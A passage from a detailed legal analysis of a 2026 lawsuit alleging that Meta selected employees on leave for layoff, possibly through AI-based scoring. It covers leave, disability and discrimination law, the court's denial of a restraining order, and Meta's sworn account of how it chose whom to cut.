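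Reports also differ on whether the plaintiffs are seeking money. HR Grapevine lists back pay and lost equity among their demands, while Finet says they want an injunction and not damages. Both could be right if the plaintiffs intend to claim money in arbitration and only want the court to protect their jobs until then. The court still has to consider the 21 claims, because a judge deciding on a preliminary injunction must assess the strength of the underlying case.

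### Leave as a "negative factor"

The Family and Medical Leave Act (FMLA) gives eligible employees up to 12 weeks of unpaid leave a year for their own serious illness, a new child or a seriously ill relative. To be eligible, employees must have worked for the employer for 12 months. When they return from leave, they have a right to the same job or an equivalent one.

Federal regulations forbid employers to interfere with these rights. The current regulation, published in the eCFR as *Protection for employees who request leave or otherwise assert FMLA rights*, bars employers from discouraging employees from taking leave or using leave as a "negative factor" in decisions such as promotions or discipline. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, Washington and seven other western states, applies the same rule to layoffs. An employee there must show that leave was more likely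 than not a negative factor in the decision. Circumstantial evidence is enough. An employer's good faith can reduce the damages, but it is not a defense to liability.

Lowering a rating because of "broken time," as one plaintiff alleges a manager did, would clearly break this rule if the time off was FMLA leave and the rating then counted in the layoff. A score that falls automatically during leave is a harder case. The same regulation bars employers from counting FMLA leave under a "no fault" attendance policy, which typically gives employees a point for each absence, whatever the reason, and penalises them once they have too many. That ban applies even if nobody resents the leave, so the plaintiffs could argue that a score with zeros for the weeks of leave also breaks the rule.

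Meta could point to another part of the regulations (Code of Federal Regulations, 2019). If a benefit plan requires a certain number of hours a year, an employee who falls short because of unpaid FMLA leave loses the benefit, so employers do not always have to treat leave as time worked. But that example concerns benefits, and the attendance rule seems closer to a score used to decide who keeps a job.

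Meta's best answer is that leave doesn't protect anyone from a layoff that would have happened anyway, because an employee on leave has no greater right to a job than if they had kept working. If a company closes a whole team, an engineer on leave loses her job along with everyone else. If it keeps most of the team and cuts the lowest scorers, it has to show that she would have been among them even if she hadn't taken leave. The regulations put the burden of proving this on the employer when it refuses to give an employee's job back.

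The alleged threat is a separate kind of interference. If the manager discouraged the man from taking FMLA leave, that could violate the act whatever criteria Meta used for the layoff. The "win-win" would also be a problem, because the regulations forbid employees to trade away future FMLA leave for another benefit from the employer. Meta could deny that the conversation took place or argue that it did not harm him.

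The test may be less favourable to plaintiffs outside the Ninth Circuit. Some other appeals courts use a three-step method in which the worker first raises an inference of unlawful conduct, the employer gives a lawful reason, and the worker must then show that the reason is a pretext. Showing pretext would be difficult if Meta's managers sincerely believed in a score that leave had distorted. Workers can also lose under the Ninth Circuit's test, as in *Brandy Williams v. G&K Services, Inc.*, where the court applied it and upheld judgment for the employer on both the leave and disability claims.

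### *Xin Liu v. Amway*

The most useful precedent for the plaintiffs is probably the Ninth Circuit's *Xin Liu v. Amway Corporation* (2003), about a scientist who was rated poorly while on leave and then laid off in a reduction in force. Liu was the most experienced of the four scientists in her department. Her first supervisor rated her 3.1 overall, one of the two highest scores in the department. She went on maternity leave in June 1998, and her new supervisor, Kha Tran, took over her work. He later testified that he had to work evenings and some weekends to "pick up the slack."

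Liu asked several times for more leave, and Tran repeatedly refused or gave her less than she wanted. When she told him about fainting spells and fatigue, he allegedly replied, "you can't die yet," because the company needed her for its projects. Around the end of September, Tran learned that his department would lose at least one position. In mid-October he called Liu in from leave and gave her a rating of 2.52, the lowest in the department and 19 percent below her previous score. He gave her the lowest possible mark, which he gave nobody else all year, for several "soft skills" and for written communication, which her previous review had praised.

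Robin Dykehouse, who was mainly responsible for choosing whom to cut, relied on the supervisors' ratings and recommendations. Amway told Liu in November that it had dismissed her. She was the only scientist in her division to lose her job involuntarily.

The trial court ruled for Amway without a trial. The appeals court voted two to one to revive Liu's federal and California leave claims because a jury could find that Tran had counted her leave against her. It rejected Amway's argument that a legitimate reduction in force ruled out liability. The court decided only that Liu had enough evidence for a trial, not that Amway had broken the law. Judge Pamela Rymer, who dissented on the leave claims, stressed that Liu accepted the reduction in force as genuine. Rymer thought Liu had no right to her job back if Amway would have eliminated her position anyway.

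*Liu* helps the plaintiffs because the final decision-maker in that case relied on a rating someone else had given. Meta says past performance ratings were among its criteria. If leave had lowered one of those ratings, Meta would have to show more than that the executive who approved the list didn't know about the leave.

But *Liu* concerned a supervisor's attitude. The judges were suspicious of Tran's ratings partly because traits such as "being upbeat" are subjective. A count of AI tokens may be a poor measure of someone's work, but it is not subjective in that way. Liu also had sworn testimony from the people involved, including Tran's estimate that he spent 30 percent of his time on her work. The Meta plaintiffs sued before they had any comparable testimony.

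The timing was also stronger evidence in Liu's case. The court treated the short gap between her leave and her dismissal as evidence of a connection, which makes sense when an employer singles out one employee. A short gap is weaker evidence when a company lays off nearly 8,000 people on one day. If 3 percent of Meta's staff were on leave that day, to take a made-up figure, about 240 people on leave would have received notices by chance alone. So the Meta scientist who heard from the company two days before she gave birth, and the manager who was 16 days into medical leave, would need more than timing to prove their claims.

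### Disability and pregnancy accommodations

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) protects workers who have a physical or mental impairment that substantially limits a major life activity and who can do the essential parts of the job, with a reasonable accommodation if they need one. Taking parental leave would not by itself give a father an ADA claim.

An employer must provide a reasonable accommodation unless it would cause undue hardship. The man who says Meta offered him no accommodation would have to prove that he had a qualifying disability, that Meta knew about it and that an accommodation would have worked. He would not have to show how Meta chose people for the layoff. Meta could answer that he never asked for anything beyond the leave, or that it offered something suitable.

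The claim that Meta dismissed someone because of a disability is harder to prove. Since 2019 the Ninth Circuit has required workers to show that the employer would not have dismissed them but for the disability, which is a stricter test than whether leave was a negative factor. Meta has said under oath that its criteria left out disability status and accommodation requests, which directly answers this claim.

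The ADA also restricts selection criteria that tend to screen out people with disabilities, unless the criteria are job-related and consistent with business necessity. This provision best fits the alleged scoring. A programmer whose injury makes him dictate code could argue that a keystroke count measures his injury rather than his work. Meta would first answer that it never used such a count. It could argue in the alternative that AI use was a legitimate job requirement, but it would then have to justify a measure it says it did not use.

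The Pregnant Workers Fairness Act, in force since 2023, requires employers to reasonably accommodate known limitations related to pregnancy or childbirth, even if they are not disabilities under the ADA. It also forbids employers to punish workers for requesting or using an accommodation. Time off to recover from childbirth can count as an accommodation, so a woman whose score fell during that time could argue that Meta punished her for taking it. Meta's best answer is that it granted the leave and cut her job for other reasons. The public accounts do not describe Meta refusing an accommodation to any pregnant plaintiff.

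### Sex and pregnancy under Title VII

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination based on sex, among other characteristics. The Pregnancy Discrimination Act of 1978 made clear that this includes discrimination based on pregnancy, childbirth and related conditions.

For disparate treatment, a plaintiff has to show that sex or pregnancy was a "motivating factor," even if Meta had other reasons as well. If Meta then showed that it would have made the same choice anyway, the plaintiff could win less, but Meta would still be liable. The law is clear, but the evidence against Meta is weak. The alleged "broken time" remark was about a man's injury. The scientist's layoff notice came close to the birth, but that alone does not show what motivated the person who chose her. In a partial dissent in *Liu*, Judge Harry Pregerson wrote that dismissing a woman because she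 took leave could count as sex discrimination, but the majority held that Liu had abandoned her Title VII claim.

The plaintiffs can prove disparate impact without showing a motive. They rely on the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, which recognised this kind of claim, and on Title VII, which now includes it. Their lawyers argue that the alleged scoring hurt women more than men. The plaintiffs would need to identify the practice and prove that it caused the difference. If they succeeded, Meta would have to show that the practice was job-related and necessary to the business. Even then, the plaintiffs could win if Meta had refused to adopt a less harmful alternative that served the same purpose.

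Title VII normally requires plaintiffs to identify the particular practice that caused the harm. But if the parts of a decision-making process cannot be separated for analysis, the whole process counts as one practice. This exception could help the plaintiffs if Meta combined several scores inseparably, but someone would still have to show what went into the process.

A bigger obstacle may be that even a severe penalty for taking leave can produce only a small difference between men's and women's layoff rates. Suppose a company employs 1,000 women, 120 of whom took leave, and 1,000 men, 60 of whom did. It lays off 20 percent of those who took leave and 10 percent of everyone else.

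| Group | Employees | Laid off | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,000 | 112 | 11.2% |
| Men | 1,000 | 106 | 10.6% |
| Took leave | 180 | 36 | 20% |
| Took no leave | 1,820 | 182 | 10% |

People who took leave were twice as likely to be laid off, a gap very unlikely to arise by chance in groups of this size. The layoff rates for women and men differed by only six people in a thousand, which chance could easily explain in a workforce of this size. A leave claim under the FMLA rests on the first gap. The four fathers can bring that claim too, but they cannot rely on the argument that the process hurt women more than men.

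All twenty-six people took leave or sought accommodations, so their cases alone cannot show that employees who did so were more likely to be laid off. To prove that, the plaintiffs would need layoff rates for comparable employees who did neither.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to make such cases a low priority. That September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, told its field offices to close by the end of the month every investigation based only on disparate impact. It gave the affected workers letters allowing them to sue on their own, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The agency also cut the jobs of many statisticians and labour economists who could have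 analysed such cases. In October a worker sued the EEOC for closing her case.

The retreat continued in 2026, when the Justice Department concluded that guidelines on disparate-impact liability under Title VII were unconstitutional, according to DLA Piper's *US federal*. The EEOC also put the repeal of its Uniform Guidelines, which cover how employers should check selection methods for disparate impact, on its regulatory agenda. As of summer 2026, the repeal was still only planned. The commission had also voted 2–1 to propose ending large employers' reports on the demographic make-up of their workforces, but Seyfarth noted that the commission would have to consider public comments before making a final rule.

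Title VII remains in force. The law firm Ogletree pointed out that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce the law's disparate-impact rules. Repealing the guidelines could hurt employers that had properly validated their selection methods, because they would lose a protection. Several states also have their own disparate-impact laws.

But the retreat matters more than usual for workers who have signed arbitration agreements. The Supreme Court held in 2002 that such an agreement does not bind the EEOC, because the agency never signed it. The EEOC could therefore investigate the whole Meta layoff and sue in open court for everyone affected. The plaintiffs can pursue their claims only individually, in arbitration, where each may have to pay for an expert to analyse much the same data.

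Jackson Lewis (2026) warned that the commission may also revisit its rules under the Pregnant Workers Fairness Act. Changing those rules could affect what counts as a reasonable accommodation, but the duty to provide one comes from the statute.

### California's rules on automated decisions

The plaintiffs also rely on the laws of the places where they worked. Some worked in California, where the family leave act largely follows the FMLA, and the court in *Liu* applied the same standards to both. California also gives women up to four months of leave for disability related to pregnancy, in addition to 12 weeks of family leave, for a total of up to about 29 weeks. A mother who took all of it could have no activity in a 26-week score, even though the law protected every day of her leave.

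California's regulations on automated-decision systems took effect on 1 October 2025, more than seven months before the layoff notices. The California Civil Rights Council's announcement, *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025), presents them as clarifying how existing discrimination law applies to AI and similar tools. The regulations' definition of an automated-decision system covers a computational process that makes an employment decision or helps a person make one. Even if people made every decision, as Meta states, the regulations could therefore apply if a director consulted a ranking before choosing.

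The definition excludes ordinary tools such as spreadsheets and databases, as long as they do not make the employment decision themselves. Meta could argue that a token dashboard only displayed information, like a spreadsheet. The plaintiffs would have a stronger case if the software had scored or ranked people.

Mayer Brown's *California Adopts New Employment AI Regulations Effective October 1, 2025* (2025) explains that such a system can violate California law if it discriminates on the basis of a protected characteristic such as gender or disability, either directly or through disparate impact. Using the system is not unlawful in itself, so the plaintiffs would still need to show discrimination. A man who took parental leave might have a stronger claim under the state's leave law, since a low score caused by his absence would not necessarily reflect his sex or a disability.

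The plaintiffs also allege that Meta failed to test its systems for bias, in violation of Californian and New York City law, The Next Web reported. California's final regulations make testing, or the lack of it, relevant evidence when a worker brings a discrimination claim or an employer defends one. A failure to test would therefore weaken Meta's defense, but it probably would not be a violation by itself. Lawyers disagree about this. Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues (2025), of the employment law firm Littler, wrote that the regulations "require anti-bias testing." New York City's law does require bias audits for some automated employment tools.

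The provision on records may be more useful. Employers must keep employment records, including data from automated-decision systems, for at least four years, according to Akin Gump's *California Civil Rights Council Approves Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025). If Meta used such a system on its California staff in spring 2026, it should still have the data in spring 2030. The rule does not give workers direct access to those records, so they would have to obtain them through discovery.

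### Which claims depend on AI

Most of the claims could succeed even if no AI was used in the layoff. Using a handwritten list of the days people had missed to choose whom to cut could violate the FMLA, just as using a software score could.

| Claim | Does it depend on AI? | What could prove it without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Leave was a negative factor (FMLA and state leave laws) | No | A manager lowered a rating because of leave, and the rating counted in the layoff |
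| A manager discouraged leave | No | Credible testimony about the alleged threat |
| Meta refused an accommodation (ADA, Pregnant Workers Fairness Act) | No | Requests for an accommodation and Meta's replies |
| Disparate treatment (Title VII, ADA) | No | Evidence that sex, pregnancy or disability motivated the choice |
| Disparate impact (Title VII, ADA) | No, but it needs a specific rule or process | A manual ranking that hurt a protected group without business need |
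| Discrimination through an automated system (California) | It needs an automated system, though not necessarily AI | A simple scoring formula could be enough |
| Failure to audit for bias (New York City) | It needs an automated tool that the city's law covers | Ordinary human judgment would not be enough |

The claims of the man who alleges a threat and the man whose manager mentioned "broken time" could therefore survive even if Meta proved that it used no software to help choose whom to lay off. Plaintiffs with no such remark or document depend much more on the alleged AI scoring, because it is their main explanation for how their leave or disability affected the choice.

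The claim about AI also connects the 26 cases. The plaintiffs worked in seven jurisdictions, had different jobs and managers, and were away for different reasons. If a shared scoring system treated all their absences as poor performance, one audit could test many of their claims. Without such a system, each plaintiff would have to show what happened on their own team.

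## The emergency request and the court order of 17 July 2026

The plaintiffs asked Orrick only to keep them employed while arbitrators heard their 21 claims, so he did not have to decide any of the claims in July. They sued on a Monday, the lawyers argued that Thursday, and he ruled on Friday, five days before the first separations. He refused to issue a temporary restraining order for any of the 26 plaintiffs. But he wrote that the claims raised "serious questions," and he told Meta to explain why it had selected for layoff four plaintiffs whose right to stay in the United States depended on their jobs.

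### Why a court could hear the request

Arbitration agreements often let a court step in early, because the two sides may need weeks to appoint an arbitrator and one of them could do lasting damage in the meantime. According to Wiessner's *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you*, the narrow exception in the Meta agreements covers orders that temporarily stop one side from taking an irreversible step.

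Companies mostly use such exceptions against people who leave with trade secrets or try to take clients and colleagues with them. If a departing engineer has copied the design of an unreleased chip, her employer can't wait two months for an arbitrator, because by then a competitor may have the design and no award of money will make it secret again. A layoff fits the exception less easily, because an employer can usually pay back lost wages. Meta's staff are also at-will employees, so Meta can end their jobs at any time for any lawful reason. CXM's *Judge Won't Block Meta AI Layoffs, But Leaves Door Open* describes using the exception against a layoff as novel.

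The plaintiffs argued that their agreements required them to arbitrate workplace disputes individually but did not cover requests for temporary relief, Wiessner reported. They got a hearing because of this argument, and Orrick weighed their request under the usual test instead of sending them to arbitration.

The order the plaintiffs wanted would have protected their jobs, pay and benefits and required Meta to preserve all its data, according to Manatt. Without access to Meta's systems, the plaintiffs could no longer save a score or copy a dashboard, and companies often delete old logs on a schedule. If Meta did have a ranking in May, losing it would leave the plaintiffs with much less evidence for their main allegation.

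Orrick denied the motion, but Meta still had to preserve evidence. A company facing a lawsuit or arbitration must keep material that it should know is relevant, and California's four-year rule on employment records also applies. A court order would still have helped the plaintiffs, because Meta could not have argued later that a log had seemed irrelevant, and anyone who deleted one would have risked contempt of court.

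### The hearing on 16 July

The plaintiffs' lawyers told Orrick that their clients would lose stock and health insurance along with their jobs and salaries. They said that without the insurance, those who were pregnant or ill might not get the medical care they needed. Barbara Cowan, one of the lawyers, said there was "no do-over" for a birth, the first weeks with a baby or medical treatment already under way.

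Erin Connell, representing Meta, replied that the workers would lose only the employer's subsidy for their insurance, not their coverage. Under COBRA, a federal law, people who lose their jobs can normally stay on the employer's health plan for 18 months if they pay the full premium. Connell said such losses were typical damages, which the plaintiffs could recover later if they won in arbitration.

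The lawyers also argued about the four plaintiffs on work visas. Meta called the threat to their immigration status speculative, but Orrick took it more seriously than the other harms. Law360's *Meta Staffers Fight Uphill To Block Allegedly AI-Targeted Cuts* reported that he indicated that day he would not immediately block most of the layoffs but would look more closely at those four. He also said he would probably rule on the preliminary injunction in August.

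### What "serious questions" means

Federal courts in California use essentially the same test for a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction. The Supreme Court set it out in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). Applicants must show that they are likely to win on the merits, that they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favours them, and that the order is in the public interest.

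The Ninth Circuit also lets applicants succeed with a weaker case on the merits if the balance of hardships tips sharply in their favour. Their case must still raise "serious questions," which roughly means questions that the judge cannot yet resolve but that have enough substance to deserve a full investigation. They must also meet the other two requirements.

| Part of the test | Usual requirement | Ninth Circuit's alternative | Orrick's view on 17 July |
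|---|---|---|---|
| Merits | Likely success | Serious questions | Serious questions, but not likely success |
| Irreparable harm | Likely | Likely | Not shown; undecided for the four visa holders |
| Balance of hardships | Favours the applicant | Sharply favours the applicant | Did not favour the plaintiffs |
| Public interest | Favours the order | Favours the order | Did not favour the plaintiffs |

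The plaintiffs therefore met one requirement of the more lenient version of the test but not the others. A judge can find "serious questions" in a case even if he expects the plaintiff to lose, as long as the plaintiff has a fair chance of winning.

### "Not in the rooms where it happened"

Orrick declined to find that the plaintiffs were likely to succeed because the evidence was conflicting and still untested. Both sides had filed sharply conflicting declarations, or written statements under oath, Sellers reported. For Meta, Doan swore that business leaders had made the layoff choices without AI. The plaintiffs could describe their own leaves, scores and conversations with managers. But "they were not in the rooms where it happened," Orrick wrote, so they had no first-hand knowledge of how Meta had drawn up the layoff list.

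An engineer who saw her AI-adoption score fall cannot swear that a director later used it to choose her for layoff unless she was present or has seen a document showing it. Only Meta had offered direct evidence of how the choices were made. Orrick said he had to take the company at its word because the plaintiffs could not present evidence to rebut it, according to Wiessner. The plaintiffs had the burden of proof because they were asking for the order, so any gap in the evidence counted against them.

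Orrick accepted Meta's account for the purposes of this motion but made no finding that it was true. In the passage Black quotes, he wrote that discovery in the arbitrations would be "necessary to test the credibility of Meta's declarants." In discovery, the plaintiffs' lawyers could ask for drafts of the layoff list, messages between the people who prepared it and records of who had opened which dashboard. They could also ask to question Doan under oath. They had no chance to do this in the four days between the complaint and the order.

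The plaintiffs needed evidence to keep their jobs during arbitration, but they would have to get most of it through arbitration, after their jobs had ended. "Meta holds virtually all the relevant information," their lawyers said. They publicly asked current and former employees who knew how Meta had used AI in the selection to contact them. One manager who had helped draw up the list could have given them the first-hand testimony they lacked.

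Some plaintiffs have first-hand evidence for parts of their claims. The man who says his manager threatened him over leave can testify about that conversation. But to stop the layoff, he would need to show who later selected him and why, and his testimony would be less useful for that.

Orrick remained open to changing his mind, but accounts differ slightly on what would persuade him. The plaintiffs' lawyers quoted him as willing to consider more evidence on "whether and how AI was used" in the layoff. Wiessner quotes a longer phrase, "whether and how AI was used in an improper manner." If both come from the same sentence, the lawyers left out an important condition. Proof that a director had asked Metamate to compare two engineers would contradict Meta's sworn account, but the plaintiffs would still have to connect that comparison to someone's leave, pregnancy or disability.

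### Four harms that arbitration could repair

The plaintiffs named five harms they called irreparable. Orrick concluded that arbitrators could repair four of them through damages, back pay or comparable relief, Manatt reports. The Supreme Court took a similar view of job loss in *Sampson v. Murray* (1974), holding that lost income after a dismissal is not normally irreparable, even if the worker has little savings or trouble finding another job. Orrick cited earlier rulings involving Hawaiian Airlines and the University of Arizona, according to Sellers.

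Health insurance was the first of the four. An arbitrator can order Meta to repay the lost subsidy and compensate someone for medical bills. Such payments work less well for a person who cannot afford the full premium, drops her insurance and puts off treatment, because money a year later would not undo the damage to her health. But she would probably need evidence that this was about to happen to her, and Meta's offer to pay 18 months of premiums made such evidence harder to produce. The offer would be a poor answer, though, if she had to give up her legal claims to accept it, as severance agreements usually require.

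Cowan's remark about a new baby concerned the loss of leave time, which no arbitrator can restore. But a restraining order would not have given the parents more free time either, because Meta had already released them from all work on 20 May. On the termination date they would lose any pay during the leave and the right to return to a job after it. An arbitrator can award the pay and order Meta to take them back. A restraining order would also have spared them from looking for work while caring for a newborn. Money is a poor substitute for that, but after *Sampson*, difficulty finding a new job rarely counts as irreparable harm.

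The unvested shares were the easiest loss to repair with money. Employees receive their stock in instalments and normally lose any unvested shares when they leave. Meta's shares trade publicly, so if an employee would have received 100 shares on 15 August, an arbitrator can look up their value. The two sides might disagree about which day's price to use, but that would affect only the amount owed.

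The plaintiffs also argued that nobody could "undo" the layoff once Meta had finished it. This is partly right, because a company that cuts a job usually reassigns or drops the work, and the job may no longer exist by the time an arbitrator rules. The arbitrator could then award future pay instead of reinstatement. The restraining order would have done little to prevent this problem, because it would have protected only 26 of the nearly 8,000 people in the layoff, and Meta would have reorganised its teams around the departure of the others.

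The plaintiffs' demands weakened their argument that the harm was irreparable. They sought reinstatement, back pay and the restoration of lost benefits and equity (Chowdhury, 2026, *Meta layoffs put four employees on visa at risk of leaving US*). If an arbitrator could grant all of that, most of the losses were not irreparable in the legal sense.

### The four visa holders

"Loss of immigration is different," Orrick wrote. Four of the plaintiffs, Does 4, 9, 15 and 26, were in the United States on temporary work visas that Meta sponsored. After their jobs ended, they would have up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change their immigration status or leave the country. This period is at the government's discretion, and the four could not work during it. An arbitrator could make Meta pay or even rehire them, but only the government could restore their immigration status.

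Meta's argument that the harm was speculative had some basis, because a visa holder who found a new sponsor in time could stay, and all four had known since 20 May that they needed to look for one. Orrick nonetheless wrote that they faced "an imminent threat of removal from the United States" unless they found work within 60 days. He called this "more than mere 'speculation,'" and said it would "likely constitute irreparable harm and may warrant injunctive relief."

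Even so, he did not protect their jobs. He said he did not yet have enough information to decide, Sellers reported. Irreparable harm is only one part of the test. Holding a visa does not make it more likely that the employer chose someone unlawfully, and the four lacked evidence on that question, as the other plaintiffs did.

Orrick therefore ordered Meta to file a declaration by 23 July explaining "how and why" it had selected each of the four plaintiffs. The order gave them a sworn explanation without waiting for discovery, but it did not cover the other 22 plaintiffs. Meta filed the declaration on the due date and gave a separate reason for each person, according to CXM's *Meta Says Humans, Not AI, Made Its Layoff Decisions*.

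But the timetable gave the four little protection. The declaration was due the day after many of the layoffs took effect, and Orrick did not postpone any layoffs while he waited for it. For a visa holder whose job ended on 22 July, a full 60-day period would run out on 20 September. By the preliminary injunction hearing on 24 August, 33 of those days would have passed.

### The balance of hardships and the public interest

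Orrick found that neither of the last two parts of the test favoured the plaintiffs. In comparing hardships, he gave less weight to the plaintiffs' losses because he had already concluded that arbitration could remedy most of them. Keeping 26 people on the payroll for some months would still have cost Meta very little beside the $125 billion or more that it planned to spend on capital projects in 2026. MLex's *US judge denies temporary restraining order for laid off Meta employees* (2026) quotes Orrick as writing that he was not "downplaying the serious consequences of being laid off from employment."

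The public interest in enforcing discrimination law would normally help workers in such a case. It is a weaker reason for an emergency order when the judge cannot yet tell whether the employer has broken that law. The workers could also still enforce the law in arbitration.

### How each side described the result

In a news release the same day, the plaintiffs' lawyers said the order "confirms that the core of this case is moving forward," Black reported. The case was continuing, with the arbitrations and the motion for a preliminary injunction still pending. But the order did not allow the discrimination claims to go ahead in court, and the arbitrations did not depend on it. The lawyers also emphasised the finding of "serious questions." Orrick did make that finding, but he declined to find that their clients were likely to win.

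Meta declined to comment on the ruling. In a later statement to Law.com, it repeated its position that the claims "lack merit and are not based on facts." Orrick, however, had found that the claims deserved investigation and that Meta's witnesses still had to answer questions.

Carlton Fields wrote that Meta had won "the first battle," while Sellers called the ruling "far from a clean win for Meta." It met the company's immediate need, because Meta could complete the layoff on schedule. The plaintiffs got another chance to persuade Orrick in August, with Meta's written response due on August 10. Parties normally cannot appeal the refusal of a temporary restraining order, but either side could appeal his decision on the preliminary injunction.

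## Meta's account of how it chose, and how that account could be tested

Meta's sworn evidence about the selection comes from two declarations by Linh Doan, the human resources director whose account Orrick accepted for the purposes of the July motion. Meta filed the first to oppose the restraining order. In it, Doan said business leaders had used seven criteria: job level, historical performance ratings, tenure, location, job function, specialised skills and the efficiency of reporting structures. Sellers reported that Doan also denied that Meta had selected any plaintiff because of leave, disability or another protected characteristic.

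Meta filed the second on 23 July, after Orrick ordered it to explain why it had selected the four visa holders. In it, Doan gave much more detail, including dates and ratings that someone with access to Meta's records could check.

### The rules for choosing

In the second declaration, as CXM describes it, Doan listed an employee's most recent rating separately from past performance, which makes eight criteria. She also called reporting structure "spans and layers," Meta's term for how many people report to a manager and how many levels separate an employee from Zuckerberg. Doan stated that Meta fixed the criteria before anyone selected individuals and that leaders could not depart from them. Each leader applied one or more of the criteria to a "decisional unit," the group of employees from which that leader had to choose.

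The phrase "one or more" let a leader cut the newest people in one unit and the lowest-rated in another. A leader who could guess whom each criterion would remove might have chosen one for that reason, even from a list that Meta had fixed in advance. To rule that out, Meta would need dated records showing when each unit chose its criteria.

Doan stated that "AI did not assist anyone in making selection decisions" and that Meta did not use AI to calculate performance scores, rank employees or produce the criteria. She also said the criteria did not include token usage, AI-adoption metrics or second-brain data.

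Doan stated that Meta launched MCI, the keystroke-tracking software, on 22 April, when the selection was "already well underway" and leaders had confirmed some decisions. If that is right, MCI could not have affected the earliest choices and had little time to affect the rest. She also swore that HR and business leaders could not access its data, but an engineer found in June that anyone inside the company could. Both statements could be true if the data became open only after the selection, or if Doan meant that leaders had no permission to look. Access logs should show which explanation is correct.

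Doan said leaders judged everyone "uniformly" and could not look up anyone's leave status during the selection. A leader choosing among hundreds of strangers might well not have known who had been away, but one who worked with a scientist every week would have noticed a three-month absence. The manager who wrote an employee's rating would nearly always have known about the leave, as Liu's supervisor at Amway did.

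### The reasons for the four visa holders

Doe 4, a scientist at level 5 on Meta's scale for non-managers, was on parental leave when Meta notified him. Doan stated that leaders had selected by job level and then by past performance, and that he had performed worse than the peers Meta kept. His rating for 2025 was "Consistently Met Expectations," which Meta described as the lowest rating that is not below expectations. Doan also stated that Meta had kept 13 people in his cohort who were on leave or had recently taken it.

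Meta's retention of 13 leave-takers is weak evidence without the number it cut. If Doe 4 was the only one, Meta cut one leave-taker in 14, or 7 percent. If it cut 12 others as well, it cut 13 of 26, or 50 percent. The date of Doe 4's rating is better evidence for Meta. His leave was still running on 20 May, so it probably began in 2026 and could not have lowered his rating for 2025 unless he had been away that year too.

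Doe 26, another level 5 scientist, got her notice less than two weeks after she returned from parental leave. Doan said leaders had applied the same two criteria to her, that Meta had cut nearly 40 percent of her team, and that nobody else it selected from her cohort had any history of leave. Meta therefore cut people who had not taken leave, but if Doe 26 was the only leave-taker in the cohort, it also cut every leave-taker there. Because Meta cut so much of her team, she could easily have lost her job even if her leave played no part, so her case alone cannot show whether it did.

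Doan said that Doe 9, a designer, lacked specialised experience that the business had come to need. Meta had approved an accommodation for Doe 9 and said that the accommodation was irrelevant to the layoff decision. Meta's stated reason does not rest on a performance rating, so any use of AI in performance reviews would not undermine it. An arbitrator could test the reason by comparing Doe 9's experience with that of the designers Meta kept, and by finding out when leaders first wrote down that they needed the missing skill.

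Meta said it chose Doe 15, an engineer, for layoff because of a rating of "Met Most Expectations," which it treats as below expectations. It said he received the rating before his health condition arose and before he asked for leave. If the dates are right, this is the strongest of the four explanations, because his later absence could not have lowered the rating.

By these descriptions, performance counted in three of the four choices, although CXM gives the number as two.

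### The plaintiffs' reply

In its full response, filed on 10 August, Meta argued that an injunction would set "a dangerous and unworkable precedent for business operations," according to MLex's *Meta opposes injunction for laid-off employees* (2026). The plaintiffs replied a week later that Meta could not categorically deny using AI in its decisions. MLex's summary of the reply, *Laid-off Meta employees file reply backing injunction in US case* (2026), mentions no specific answer to the reasons Meta gave for the four visa holders. The plaintiffs also said that Orrick did not need to resolve all 25 claims to prevent the most serious injuries. July reports had listed 21 claims, so the plaintiffs may have added some.

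Their point about categorical denials is somewhat persuasive. Doan can swear to the criteria and instructions Meta gave its leaders. But many leaders chose the nearly 8,000 people to lay off, and Metamate was available inside the company throughout. To know that no leader asked it whom to cut, she would have had to question all of them or search the tool's logs. Still, if Doan doesn't know whether any leader used AI, that isn't evidence that one did.

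### Human decisions based on software-made ratings

Even a complete search of that kind would leave a larger problem, because software can influence a decision that a person makes. Suppose a director receives a spreadsheet of 50 engineers, sorts it by the latest performance rating and cuts the bottom five. She could truthfully swear that she made every decision and that AI selected nobody, even if software had produced the ratings by counting AI-written code and had therefore already determined most of the result.

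The plaintiffs allege something like this as well as direct use of AI, and Doan's second declaration answers only some versions of it.

| How software could have shaped a rating | Doan's sworn answer, as CXM reports it |
|---|---|
| AI calculated the rating | She denies that Meta used AI to calculate performance scores |
| AI ranked employees against each other | She denies it |
| A manager marked someone down for using AI too little | None; Meta has denied it elsewhere |
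| A manager relied on a count of code, messages or tokens | None reported |
| A manager drafted the review with Metamate | None reported |

Her denial that AI calculated "performance scores" could cover annual ratings, or only scores that leaders might have used for the layoff. Its scope also depends on what she means by AI. Few people would call a program AI if it only adds up an engineer's tokens, so a manager could have relied on that total without making her statement false.

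According to CXM, the main gap in the declaration is that it does not mention AI adoption. The week before, Meta had denied that AI usage counted in reviews, but the September change to its review guidance makes that denial doubtful.

Doan gave the year for only one rating, Doe 4's, which was for 2025, before AI-driven impact became a core expectation. If leaders mostly used ratings from that year, Metamate may have mattered more than token counts, because some employees were already using it to write reviews. A Metamate draft based on a year of documents and messages could have understated the work of someone who was away for four months, unless the manager corrected it.

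Ratings can also be unreliable even when no software is involved. Nicolas Franchet, the former senior director suing over Meta's 2025 cuts, alleges Meta introduced a new "lowest performer" category shortly before that layoff and used a less rigorous review than usual, according to Gizmodo. If he is right, it matters when a manager gave a rating and whether the manager knew a layoff was coming.

### The records that would settle it

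Meta should hold records that could confirm or contradict most of what Doan swore. The plaintiffs would have to seek them in arbitration.

| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Selection spreadsheets | What leaders saw about each employee, such as a rating, a token count or an "AI Native" label |
| Instructions to managers | When Meta fixed the criteria, and what it told leaders about leave and AI tools |
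| Dated drafts of the list | When each name first appeared, and whether the person had asked for leave by then |
| Rating inputs | Whether reviewers counted AI use, and whether they allowed for months away |
| System logs | Who opened a dashboard or the tracking data, and what leaders asked Metamate |

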